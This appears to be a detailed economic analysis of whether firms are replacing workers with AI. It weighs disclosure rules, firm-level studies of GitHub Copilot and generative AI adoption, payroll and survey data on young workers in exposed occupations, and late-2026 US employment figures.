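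Expecting AI to take over a job is a much better reason not to hire than to lay someone off. Suppose recruiting and training someone for the same job costs $30,000. If the employer gains $20,000 a year from the hire, it needs 18 months to recover that cost, so if it expects AI to take over in 12, it should leave the post empty. Employers who sincerely expect AI to take over jobs should therefore cut hiring before they lay people off, which is the order that Anthropic's customers and the British executives in the NBER survey described.

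An employer's commitments can help show whether it is sincerely betting on AI or using it as a pretext for layoffs. A sincere employer will have chosen a system, set aside money for it and named the tasks it will take over. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) makes a similar point about AI plans in general, saying that a plan that can't name the work it will redesign "looks a lot like plain cost cutting". By this standard, Klarna's bet was sincere, but an announcement that AI will "change how we work" commits the employer to almost nothing.

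### What the law makes employers disclose

Since March 2025, New York has asked employers that file mass-layoff notices whether "technological innovation or automation" is a reason for the job losses. An employer that ticks the box must name the technology, such as AI or robots. State law requires businesses with at least 50 full-time employees in New York to give 90 days' notice of a mass layoff, which generally means 250 people, or 25 if they make up a third of the staff at a site.

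Almost a year later, Bloomberg reported that about 160 companies, including Amazon and the bank Goldman Sachs, had filed notices and that none had ticked the box. This result depends on how willing employers are to admit that AI caused layoffs, so it doesn't show that AI caused none of them. Suppose AI had replaced workers in 10% of the filings. The chance of seeing no ticks among 160 companies would be about 1 in 3,700 if half of those employers would admit it, but 1 in 5 if only a tenth would.

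Employers have little reason to tick the automation box on New York's form. Doing so invites bad publicity, and a company with several reasons for a layoff can convince itself that automation was not really one of them. The form could still be useful for checking a company's other statements. If a company tells investors that AI made 500 jobs unnecessary and tells New York that automation played no part in the same cuts, at least one of those statements is misleading. Amazon left the box empty, which is consistent with what Jassy told investors in October 2025.

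A ticked box would show that the employer thought technology had contributed to a layoff, but not whether it bought the technology to cut jobs. The form also leaves out attrition, unfilled posts and most contractors.

A federal bill would fill some of those gaps. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025, and the Senate referred it to its committee on health, education, labor and pensions. As introduced, the bill would require large companies and federal agencies to tell the Department of Labor every quarter how many people they had laid off because of AI, how many they had hired because of it, how many positions they had left unfilled and how many employees they were retraining. The department would publish the results.

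Counting empty posts would be the biggest improvement, but also the hardest to do honestly. The growing retailer would have to report the 14 jobs it never created, based on its own guess about how many people it would have needed without AI. Two identical companies could report 14 and zero, and an auditor would struggle to prove either wrong.

The retraining figures might reveal more about intent, since they would show whether a company that cut jobs because of AI had also tried to keep those workers. That is one of the four tests of deliberate replacement. The most useful document would still be the business case for the AI system, which neither New York's form nor the Senate bill requires. To learn about motive, a government could require employers to keep the business case whenever they attribute a mass layoff to AI, and to show it to inspectors in confidence. That would probably make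 some employers more careful about what they blame on AI, though it might also lead them to write their business cases differently.

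## What studies of individual firms find

Outsiders can rarely check an employer's explanation for job cuts, so economists instead compare changes in hiring at firms that adopted AI and firms that did not. Unlike a press release, this comparison can show how adopters would have hired without AI, but only if both groups would otherwise have hired in the same way, which is usually not the case.

### Adopters were already growing faster

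*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) tracks 5,414 large companies in the Americas and Europe from January 2021 to June 2025. All of them already paid for GitHub's service for storing and reviewing code. In January 2023, GitHub began offering businesses Copilot, an AI assistant that suggests code and answers programmers' questions. By June 2025, 62% of the companies had bought it.

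The companies that bought Copilot were already growing faster than the others before the business version went on sale. Their workforces grew by 10.5% in the year to September 2022, compared with 5.4% at the other companies. Buyers were also more than twice as large on average. Economists call this problem selection. Firms choose whether to adopt AI, and whatever leads them to adopt it or not may also affect how many people they hire.

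Selection can make AI appear to either cut jobs or create them. The companies that later bought Copilot hired heavily during the technology boom of 2021 and slowed down sharply in 2022. Because the boom had ended, their technical hiring fell by 10.1% relative to other companies from before to after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so the drop doesn't measure Copilot's effect. Most of the people hired during the boom stayed, so the same comparison using headcount shows a 6.7% relative increase in the buyers' technical staff, which doesn't measure Copilot's effect either.

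### Contract dates set before the product existed

Raymond and Dillon needed something unrelated to hiring plans that led some companies to adopt Copilot earlier than others, and they used the dates of the companies' contract reviews with GitHub. At a large company, lawyers, security staff and buyers have to vet new software before programmers can install it, and bringing them together for a single purchase takes time. They already meet about once a year to review the company's existing GitHub contract, so that is a convenient time to add Copilot. GitHub had the next review dates on file by December 2022, a month before the launch, and the dates mostly depended on when each company had first signed up.

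Economists call an outside push like this an instrument. It works somewhat like a lottery, in that companies reviewed in February tended to get Copilot sooner than those reviewed in November. A year after their reviews, companies were about 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than companies still waiting for a review.

Raymond and Dillon measured the effect on hiring with a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose a bank and an airline each hire 50 programmers a quarter. After its review, the bank hires 40. The airline, still waiting for its review, hires 45. The bank's hiring fell by ten, but the airline's fell by five without a review, so the method attributes only the other five to the review. This is valid if the bank's hiring would have fallen by the same amount as the airline's without the review.

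That assumption looks reasonable. Companies with early and late reviews had similar hiring rates, industries and shares of junior staff. Those with early reviews were larger, because GitHub's sales teams had pursued the biggest customers early in the year. But the results barely changed when Raymond and Dillon allowed for different trends at large and small companies.

The last step is to estimate the effect of Copilot from the effect of a review. Suppose 100 equally large companies reach their reviews and 20 of them buy Copilot as a result. If total hiring falls by 4% and the review changed nothing at the other 80, hiring at the 20 must have fallen by about 20%. This result applies only to companies that bought Copilot because of a review, not to those that would have bought it anyway or those that never wanted it.

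### Sixteen fewer hires a quarter

Twelve months after a review, companies were hiring 7.6% fewer technical workers than companies still waiting for one. This average includes companies that didn't buy Copilot. Raymond and Dillon estimate that Copilot cut quarterly technical hiring by 29%, from about 55 people to 39, at companies that adopted it because of the review. The average company in the study had more than 8,000 employees, so the drop in hiring was less than 0.2% of its workforce each quarter, and it would not appear in any tally of announced layoffs.

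The table gives their estimates for these companies a year after the review, with the statistical margins converted to percentages.

| Effect of adopting Copilot on | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Technical hires | −29% | −61% to +9% |
| Hires of junior software engineers | −40% | −72% to +1% |
| Hires of experienced software engineers | −15% | −56% to +64% |
| Technical separations | +17% | −28% to +89% |

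The intervals are wide because a review changed the decision at only about a fifth of companies. The 7.6% fall is statistically significant, which is good evidence that hiring fell, but 29% is only a rough estimate of how much it fell.

The finding that companies didn't shed existing staff is also less certain than it may sound. Across all the companies that reached a review, separations rose by a statistically insignificant 2.9%, and the data rule out a rise of more than about 12%. But for the companies that adopted because of the review, the data don't rule out a much larger rise. Separations also include both layoffs and resignations. If programmers resigned less often because other employers had fewer openings, layoffs could have risen without changing the total.

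Technical headcount may have fallen, but by too little for the study to detect reliably. The average company employed 823 technical workers and hired about 18 a month, so cutting that hiring by 7.6% for a year would shrink the technical staff by about 2%, close to the study's estimate of 1.6%. Raymond and Dillon calculate that they could reliably detect a gap only once it reached about 3.5%, which would take roughly two years.

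### Beginners who write code

The fall in hiring was concentrated among juniors in technical jobs that involve a lot of coding. Raymond and Dillon had an AI model read job descriptions and score how much of each job consisted of coding, from 47% for software engineers down to 5% for design engineers. Hiring did not fall more in code-heavy jobs as a whole, or among juniors as a whole. Before Copilot, 72% of junior technical hires went into the four most code-heavy types of job, and they estimate that adoption cut this share to 52%. The statistical evidence that juniors in these jobs fared worse than experienced workers is much stronger than the evidence for any of the percentages in the table.

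Companies kept hiring experienced software engineers but became more selective. The new hires had about 1.3 more years of potential experience, and the share with a master's degree or doctorate rose by 4.7 percentage points.

This can happen even though AI assistants often help beginners most, as Raymond and two other economists found in customer support. As at the translation agency, higher output per worker protects jobs only if there is enough demand for the extra output. Senior engineers may also use Copilot for work they would once have handed to a junior.

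### How much of the hiring slump was Copilot

Contract reviews might coincide with annual budgets, in which case companies could have cut hiring then even without Copilot. Raymond and Dillon found that reviews before Copilot's launch had no effect on technical hiring, although they could follow companies for only two quarters after each review. Companies also hired as many accountants after a review as before, whereas a general hiring freeze should have reduced accountant hiring too. Technical hiring fell gradually, mostly in the third and fourth quarters after the review, as programmers received their Copilot licences, and a budget cut would probably have reduced it sooner.

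By coincidence, technical hiring across all the companies in the study also fell by 29% between 2022 and 2024, from about 55 people a quarter to 39. This decline began in March 2022, ten months before the launch of Copilot. Even at companies that never adopted Copilot, the average monthly hiring rate dropped from 2.7% in January 2022 to 1.8% in December 2024, so the overall decline should not be read as the effect of Copilot.

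Raymond and Dillon estimate Copilot's contribution in three ways. If every company responded to its review like the average one, Copilot explains 10% of the slump. Counting only the adopters whose decision depended on the review gives 19%. If all adopters cut hiring by as much as those companies did, Copilot explains 51%. The last assumption is strong, but even under it, about half of the slump had other causes, such as higher interest rates or the correction of earlier over-hiring.

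The data end in June 2025. Until then, Copilot mainly completed code and answered questions while a programmer worked. Businesses did not yet widely use coding agents that carry out whole tasks, so the effect today could be much larger. It could also be smaller if some companies cut hiring because they expected too much of Copilot and have since changed their minds. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and provided the study's unusually good data. Microsoft's preferred result is hard to guess, since some customers would like to hear that they need fewer junior programmers and others would not.

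### Why other studies disagree

*Firms' GitHub Copilot adoption and labor market outcomes for software engineers* (Baird and colleagues, 2026) reached the opposite result for the same product. It found that companies with Copilot were around 3–5% more likely to hire a software engineer in a given month, mainly because they were more likely to hire at entry level. Selection could explain this, since growing companies tend to both buy Copilot and hire. The two studies also use different measures. Baird and colleagues looked at whether a company hired anyone, while Raymond and Dillon found that companies were about as likely to hire as before but hired fewer people.

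The companies in the two studies may also differ in size. According to Probabl's *How AI coding assistants are reshaping enterprise demand for skills*, Baird and colleagues, who work at LinkedIn and GitHub, tracked tens of thousands of enterprises. Many of these are probably smaller than the companies in Raymond and Dillon's study. When software becomes cheaper to write, a small firm may start projects it could not previously afford and hire people to work on them.

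Evidence of fewer jobs for juniors extends beyond Copilot. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) used online résumés from about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 US firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its operations, as 10,433 firms had by March 2025. In the May 2026 version of the paper, junior employment at adopters was about 9% lower than at other firms six quarters after AI began to spread, while senior employment kept growing as before. The main cause was slower hiring, as juniors at adopting firms became less likely to leave.

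Hosseini and Lichtinger had no equivalent of the contract reviews, so selection is a greater concern. But they found that junior employment had followed similar paths at adopters and other firms from 2015 to 2022, and that the gap remained when they compared juniors with seniors at the same firm. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* reports the objection that a general hiring slowdown can still produce such a gap. If a firm stops hiring at every level but keeps promoting people, each promotion removes a junior and adds a senior. Raymond and Dillon's result is less open to this objection because they measured hiring at each level directly.

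Firms in Britain where AI could do more of the work have also slowed their hiring, especially of juniors, according to a study that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites. The study measured how much of the work AI could do, so it can't show whether the firms were using AI.

The strongest contrary evidence comes from Denmark. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked their answers to government records of pay, hours and employment. The workers were in 11 occupations that AI chatbots could affect early, including software development, customer support and accounting. Workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots did not change how many people they hired or lost, even among early-career workers. Using chatbots also had no effect on workers' earnings or hours, and the data rule out an average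 effect of more than 2%.

The Danish study also shows why earlier records matter. Chatbot users whose employers encouraged them earned about 9% more than similar workers who didn't use chatbots and had no such encouragement. Survey data alone might have suggested that chatbots caused the difference, but government records showed that it existed before ChatGPT.

Danish law probably doesn't explain why hiring didn't fall, because hiring and firing are about as easy in Denmark as in the US. More likely, the Danish workplaces had changed less. Encouraging employees to use a chatbot is a smaller change than buying a coding assistant for most of a company's programmers. In the Danish survey, 85% of chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks.

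Selection might also have hidden a fall in hiring caused by AI, if the workplaces that encouraged chatbots would otherwise have hired more than the rest. Humlum and Vestergaard allowed for earlier trends, but they had no random variation in who adopted chatbots. They also point out that a comparison between adopters and non-adopters would miss part of the effect if employers in both groups cut hiring because they expected AI to take over work.

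### When losses and gains offset each other

AI can also reduce work in one part of a firm while total employment hardly changes. Menaka Hampole and colleagues studied US firms' use of AI between 2010 and 2023, mostly before generative AI. According to Hosseini and Lichtinger's summary of the study, firms wanted fewer people for work that AI could do (the displacement effect), but the resulting productivity gains let them expand employment elsewhere (the productivity effect), and the net change was small.

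Hampole and colleagues also found that demand for workers depends on how AI's abilities are spread across a job. According to *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), demand for an occupation fell when AI could do more of its tasks on average, but it fell less when AI's abilities were concentrated in a few tasks. One possible reason is that workers can then concentrate on the other tasks, which they can't do if AI does a little of everything. For example, a support worker who no longer has to log cases can spend the time calming upset customers.

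Total headcount is a poor indicator of whether AI is replacing workers, because the net changes are small. Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, had an AI model read the annual reports of 510 large US companies and rate their AI adoption from 1 (none) to 5 (deeply embedded in the business). In 2025, 11% of the companies scored 5. Outside the technology sector, companies that scored 2 to 4 had 2–6% fewer employees than those that scored 1, after adjusting for lasting differences between companies and for yearly changes common to all of them. Companies that scored 5 had about a fifth more employees than those that scored 1, and in the technology sector they had over a third more.

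Yu and colleagues present these results as correlations, which don't show that using a little AI destroys jobs or that using a lot creates them. They think the most likely explanation for the larger workforces is that big companies adopt AI earlier because they have more money and data. Their study is evidence against very large job losses at the companies that use AI most, but it can't detect the loss of a few junior posts at a growing company.

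### Displaced incumbents and missing entrants

Raymond and Dillon contrast two studies of earlier automation. James Bessen and colleagues found that industrial automation in the Netherlands displaced people who already worked at the firms, while Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found that robots in Germany mainly affected young people entering the labour market. Raymond and Dillon place Copilot closer to the German pattern, in which the people who lose out, like the 14 whom the retailer never hired, don't know it.

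Reduced hiring may also hurt existing workers. Raymond and Dillon note that when many firms hire less, these workers get fewer outside offers and have less power to bargain over pay. Firms could also run short of senior engineers in a few years if they stop training juniors now. But a junior who can't get a job at a large company that uses Copilot may find one at a smaller firm, or in a technical job that involves less coding. Studies of individual firms can't track these people, so they can't measure how many jobs the whole economy loses.

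### What a fall in hiring says about motive

Raymond and Dillon can show that Copilot reduced hiring, but not whether companies bought it for that reason. Suppose a company's technical hiring falls from 55 workers a quarter to 39. The hiring records would look the same whether the finance chief approved Copilot on condition that technical departments gave up 16 posts a quarter, or 16 team leaders noticed that their projects were on schedule and decided not to ask for another junior.

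Job advertisements for technical posts fell by 14% a year after a review, although this estimate is only weakly significant. Companies took no longer than before to fill the posts they did advertise, which suggests that they chose to open fewer posts rather than struggled to find suitable people. This doesn't show whether finance chiefs or team leaders made the choice. The gradual fall in hiring is consistent with team leaders learning what Copilot could do, but also with a plan to reduce hiring once everyone had a licence.

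The timing of the decline that Hosseini and Lichtinger found points more towards a plan. Junior employment began to fall in early 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release, when few firms could have automated much work with it. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over, as the comparison of hiring and layoff costs would predict. That would be deliberate replacement based on a forecast. However, they could not test this with their data, and other factors were also slowing hiring in early 2023.

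The 29% estimate applies only to companies that bought Copilot once an annual contract review made it convenient. A company determined to replace programmers would probably have bought Copilot as soon as it went on sale, whatever the date of its review. Such companies would not have affected the estimate, so it is a poor guide to what happened to their hiring. If hiring fell by anything like 29% at the companies the estimate does cover, AI can reduce hiring substantially without an urgent plan to replace anyone, though some of these companies may have had such a plan and been slow to carry it out.

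Most research on firms doesn't record what the firms wanted from AI. Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, reviewed 44 recent studies of firms and found that only four considered what the AI was for. He argues that researchers should study each use of AI separately, because one firm may use it for several purposes, such as cutting costs, winning customers and developing new products. Even the ratings that Yu and colleagues used don't separate these aims. To score 4, a company must expect a financial benefit from AI, which can be either cost savings or extra revenue.

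Business cases could fill this gap. Raymond and Dillon mention that managers who want to buy software outside the normal schedule have to write a justification for it, and many companies probably prepare something similar for an annual review. Suppose researchers matched these documents to Copilot licences and hiring records, and found that half the companies had counted on hiring fewer people. If an average fall of 29% came from a 58% fall at those companies and none at the others, that would be strong evidence that companies had planned it. If hiring fell by 29% in both groups, the fall would look more like a by-product.

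The documents would have to date from the purchase, and researchers would need the staffing budgets to check that companies removed the posts. The two groups might also differ in other ways. For example, a company that counts on hiring fewer people may already expect weak sales, and weak sales could themselves make its hiring fall further. Comparing early and late contract reviews separately within each group would help, but the intervals around the estimates, already wide with 5,414 companies, would widen.

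## What labour-market data show

Economists use national household surveys and payroll records to check whether employment has fallen in the occupations where AI can do the most work. The surveys cover people wherever they work, including those whom researchers lose track of when they study individual firms.

### Exposure and use

Researchers compare occupations by their AI exposure scores, which estimate how much of each occupation's work AI could do or help with. The most widely used scores come from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who rated the tasks in each US occupation. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if that would need software built around the model, and 0 otherwise.

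Eloundou's scores describe whether language models could speed up a task. In a 2026 report for Anthropic, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory note that authorising drug refills scores 1, although they had never seen Claude do it. By the same scores, language models could speed up 94% of the tasks in computer and mathematical jobs, but Claude covered only 33%.

Massenkoff and McCrory built a measure called observed exposure, which counts a task only if AI could speed it up and people already use Claude for it at work. Tasks that Claude automates get full weight, and tasks it helps a person do get half. Suppose support workers spend 40% of the week on queries that Claude answers alone, 30% on replies it helps them draft, and 30% on calming upset customers without it. The job's observed exposure is 40% plus half of 30%, or 55%. Computer programmers have the highest score, at 75%. About 30% of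 workers, including cooks and lifeguards, score zero.

Even a score of 75% doesn't mean that AI does three-quarters of programmers' work. Employed Americans aged 18 to 64 spent only 4.1% to 6.3% of their working hours using generative AI between late 2024 and mid-2026, according to survey figures cited by Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*

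Exposed workers also differ from others in ways that have nothing to do with AI. Before ChatGPT, the most exposed quarter of workers earned 47% more than those with no exposure and were almost four times as likely to have a graduate degree. Anything that hurts well-paid office workers can therefore look like an effect of AI.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence of lost jobs comes from ADP, a payroll company. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows a fixed set of ADP's client firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these firms had between 3.5 million and 5 million full-time employees in any month. The study sorts occupations into five groups by Eloundou's scores and compares employment by age within each group.

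Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (89 workers rather than 110 for every 100 at the start). The gap was 15% in July 2025.

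Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues report no widespread displacement. People aged 22 to 25 made up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups. The shortfall in young workers therefore equals at most about 1.2% of the sample's employment, which is easy to overlook in the total.

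The gap comes from hiring, as in the studies of individual firms. Young workers in occupations exposed to AI did not quit or lose their jobs more often than before. Base pay hardly differed by exposure, though the records do not include bonuses or shares.

The study also uses Anthropic's data to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to Claude from those where they work with it. When all the usage measures are considered together, a typical increase in automated use is associated with about 10% lower employment among the youngest workers. More collaborative use has no clear association with their employment and is associated with slightly higher employment among workers over 40. This is the study's best evidence that AI plays a part, because higher interest rates wouldn't obviously produce that pattern.

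Massenkoff and McCrory looked for the same effect in the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the US unemployment rate. They measured how often people aged 22 to 25 started a new job in a highly exposed occupation. Since ChatGPT's release, that rate has averaged about 14% lower than in 2022, with no such drop among workers over 25. Young people's entry into unexposed jobs has stayed at about 2% a month.

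The 14% figure is barely statistically significant, and unemployment among young workers in exposed occupations has stayed flat. Some of those who weren't hired may have kept their old jobs, taken different ones or gone back to school. Others may never have had a job, so they would have no previous occupation in the survey data and wouldn't be counted as unemployed programmers or accountants.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and ageing

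In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), both economists at Google, argue that the decline began too early for AI to have caused it. They found that job advertisements for the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Federal Reserve began its steepest interest-rate rises in forty years and more than six months before ChatGPT was released. Technical hiring at the companies Raymond and Dillon studied also began to fall in March 2022.

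Almost half of the decline that the payroll study first reported for young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, before OpenAI launched its business version of ChatGPT that August. Iscenko and Curto Millet also point out that about 38% of the most exposed workers are in information, finance and professional services, compared with less than 2% of the least exposed. They consider these sectors especially sensitive to borrowing costs.

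Ageing can make a general hiring freeze look like a freeze on hiring young people, just as promotions can make it look like a freeze on hiring juniors. Suppose an occupation has 1,000 workers at each age from 22 to 65 and hires nobody for a year. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the 22–25 group shrinks from 4,000 to 3,000. The 26–30 group gains 1,000 people and loses 1,000, so it stays the same size. Employment of the youngest workers falls by 25% even though employers treated every age alike. In occupations exposed to AI, advertisements for junior and senior posts fell roughly in parallel, as they would in a general freeze.

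These arguments explain the beginning of the decline better than the rest of it. The gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked. It also appears among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree. In both groups, hiring patterns in exposed and unexposed jobs are more alike, so ageing is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Controlling for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changes the result, but that measure predates 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss the effect of higher rates on software or finance. Meng and Chen cite a Census Bureau study in which Lee Tucker attributes up to a quarter of a similar decline to monetary policy.

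Critics have also blamed over-hiring in technology, remote work and pandemic distortions (Fortune, 2026). Leaving out technology firms or computer occupations makes little difference to the payroll results, which counts against the over-hiring explanation. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that remote work accounts for much of the link between AI exposure and junior hiring in online profiles and job advertisements, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not reproduce this with payroll data.

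AI's effect is harder to separate from that of education. Young workers' employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation reduces the gap to 9 points. Something else may have hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Alternatively, the adjustment may remove part of AI's real effect, since AI is good at the kind of formal knowledge that universities teach.

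The pandemic also affected these figures. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points relative to other occupations by mid-2020 and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of the fall reversed that gain, and the remaining 17 put exposed occupations below their initial relative position.

ADP's clients are also larger than the average firm. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The gaps are similar in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They differ mostly in education, health and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey. The national shortfall is therefore probably well below 19%, but it may be just as large in office-based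 industries.

In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the latest results, Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the data describe patterns but can't alone establish how much AI caused them. They add that estimates that account for changes in each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to technical choices. AI probably explains some of the gap, especially the widening since 2024, but nobody has measured how much.

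### Fewer openings or different jobs

Employment figures don't show whether jobs have changed. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* studies this using about 9.4 million US job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025. The researchers used a language model to list the tasks in each advertisement and judge which ones generative AI could greatly speed up. They tracked the average exposure of all advertised work to generative AI.

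Suppose half of all advertisements are for analysts, whose tasks are 60% exposed, and half are for nurses, whose tasks are 20% exposed. Average exposure is 40%. If analysts' share of advertisements drops to 40%, the average falls to 36%, although neither job has changed. If their share stays at half but employers drop some tasks from the analyst job, making it 50% exposed, the average falls to 35%.

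From the third quarter of 2023, shifts in which jobs firms advertised accounted for 52% of the fall in average exposure, changes to the tasks within similar jobs accounted for 39.5%, and the two acting together accounted for the rest. For senior posts, 71% of the fall came from firms advertising a different mix of jobs. For junior posts, changes in the mix and in the tasks both mattered.

The shift in the mix of job advertisements has the same possible explanations as the payroll results. Because it is a shift in shares, it could also occur if hospitals advertised more nursing jobs, even if no firm wanted fewer analysts. Interest rates are less likely to explain the changes in tasks, because expensive borrowing gives an employer little reason to rewrite an analyst's duties. If employers dropped those tasks because AI now does them, they have automated parts of jobs that still exist, which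 a count of employment would miss.

### No broad shift

The Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale University, tracks what share of the whole workforce, across all ages, works in each occupation. In an article for Brookings, its researchers explained that if AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people should be working in the occupations most at risk. They found that the labour market was broadly stable over the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release.

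The Lab's update of 14 October 2026 had similar results. It found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Changes in the mix of occupations also had not clearly followed the arrival of AI.

Recent graduates, who should be especially vulnerable, had no clear rise in unemployment in the summer of 2026. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, compared them with older graduates and with young people without degrees. The increase was not statistically significant, even when they counted graduates who wanted a job but weren't officially unemployed.

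The Budget Lab's result is compatible with the payroll study's. A shortfall of about 1% of total employment, confined to one age group, would barely change the mix of occupations, particularly if older workers in the same occupations were gaining jobs.

### How many lost jobs the data could miss

A finding of no effect is informative only if the study had enough statistical power, which is the chance of detecting an effect of a given size when the effect is real. With a small sample or noisy data, even a large loss of jobs can be statistically indistinguishable from zero.

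Meng and Chen checked this by recreating the Budget Lab's comparison with the Current Population Survey. Between early 2022 and early 2026, employment in more exposed occupations grew about 1.3% faster than in less exposed ones. The 95% confidence interval runs from a relative fall of about 5% to a relative rise of about 8%.

They then asked how much employment would have fallen if firms had turned all the time that AI saves into lower employment. Workers' own estimates imply that an hour of using AI saves about 0.36 hours. At that rate, employment in the more exposed occupations would have fallen by roughly 4.6% relative to the others. The data cannot rule this out, because the bottom of the confidence interval corresponds to a slightly larger loss, about 0.39 hours of employment for every hour of AI use.

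Workers reported saving 1.4% to 2.2% of all working hours. In an economy with about 160 million workers, that equals the hours of 2.2 million to 3.5 million jobs, several times the job losses that American finance chiefs expected for 2026. Many of the people affected could have found other work.

The best estimate is still a small relative gain, so this doesn't mean that AI eliminated millions of jobs. Most Danish chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, and the interval rules out much larger losses, such as a 10% relative fall in exposed occupations. The calculation also assumes, among other things, that time spent using AI rises in proportion to exposure and that every occupation responds in the same way. The margin is narrow enough that one version of the test excluded full conversion until Meng and Chen ran more simulations.

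Unemployment figures can also miss large job losses. Massenkoff and McCrory estimate that they could detect an extra rise in unemployment of about one percentage point among the most exposed quarter of workers, or about 400,000 more people unemployed at any one time. But in Meng and Chen's calculation, 45% of unemployed people find work or stop looking each month. Keeping unemployment up by 400,000 would therefore take about 180,000 extra job losses every month, or more than two million a year. Steady losses slightly below that rate could go undetected.

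The comparison should still show a white-collar recession in which unemployment among the most exposed workers doubled from 3% to 6%. National unemployment also doubled in the 2007–2009 recession.

### The official figures

US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.1% in October. Payrolls fell by 6,000 in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of about 90,000 (Rainey, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, 2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics called payrolls "essentially unchanged" (Newsroom America, *US Payrolls Essentially Unchanged in November, Jobless Rate Holds at 4.0%*, 2026).

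Unemployment fell because people left the labour force, which shrank by about 178,000 in the month and a million in a year. That could hide some job losses to AI, since people who give up looking for work no longer count as unemployed. But ageing and lower immigration also shrink the labour force. Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) puts unemployment at 6.9 million people. Adding the full one-million fall in the labour force to that figure would raise the unemployment rate to only about 4.6%.

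November's job losses by industry aren't evidence of AI automation either. Leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs, and language models can't do work such as waiting tables. Manufacturing gained 13,000, helped by investment in AI. Hourly pay rose by 3% over the year while prices rose by about 3.7%, so real wages fell. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) suggests that employers may be slowing their hiring because of high interest rates and inflation.

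Official statistics also cover layoffs, hiring, productivity and labour share. This table compares how each would change under large-scale replacement with how it changes in an ordinary slump.

| Measure | Large-scale replacement by AI | Ordinary slump |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | Rises mostly in exposed occupations, unless people find other work or stop looking | Rises in many occupations |
| Layoffs | Rise in exposed occupations, or stay flat if firms only stop hiring | Rise wherever sales fall |
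| Hiring | Falls in exposed occupations while output holds up | Falls along with output |
| Output per worker | Grows faster | Slows or falls at first |
| Labour share | Falls and stays lower | Often rises at first, because profits fall faster than pay |

In the payroll records, hiring and separations have both fallen since 2022, whether or not the jobs are exposed to AI. Mass dismissals because of AI would have pushed separations up. If employers were using AI instead of filling vacancies, that would be much harder to distinguish from the general reluctance to hire.

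Layoffs usually range from 1.5 million to 1.8 million a month. Another 180,000 a month would fit within that range, so layoff statistics would reveal only a large change.

Productivity growth is a better test because it separates replacement of workers from weak sales. Oxford Economics found that it had not generally sped up, but this test could also miss a lot of replacement. If firms produced the same output with 2.2% less labour, output per worker would be about 2.2% higher. Over three and a half years, that would add roughly 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which normal fluctuations could hide.

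Labour's share of national income would move even less. If workers receive 60% of national income and lose 2.2% of their pay while output stays the same, their share would fall to about 58.7%. It would fall by less if workers who lost their jobs found other ones, and a rise in profits unrelated to AI could lower the share by as much.

### What totals can reveal about motive

National employment figures combine employers that hire or cut jobs for different reasons. Suppose an insurer leaves 60 claims jobs empty as part of a plan to replace workers, while a competitor hires 60 claims handlers. Total employment stays the same, so the plan doesn't show up in the figures. If employment falls by 60 instead, the total doesn't show whether the cause was a plan or many managers' independent decisions, and neither do one company's hiring records.

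The link between automated use of Claude and falling youth employment is the closest these data come to evidence about purpose. But the usage data cover how people used a chatbot, often on their own initiative. A junior accountant's use of Claude on a spreadsheet is not evidence of why the firm's board bought a licence.

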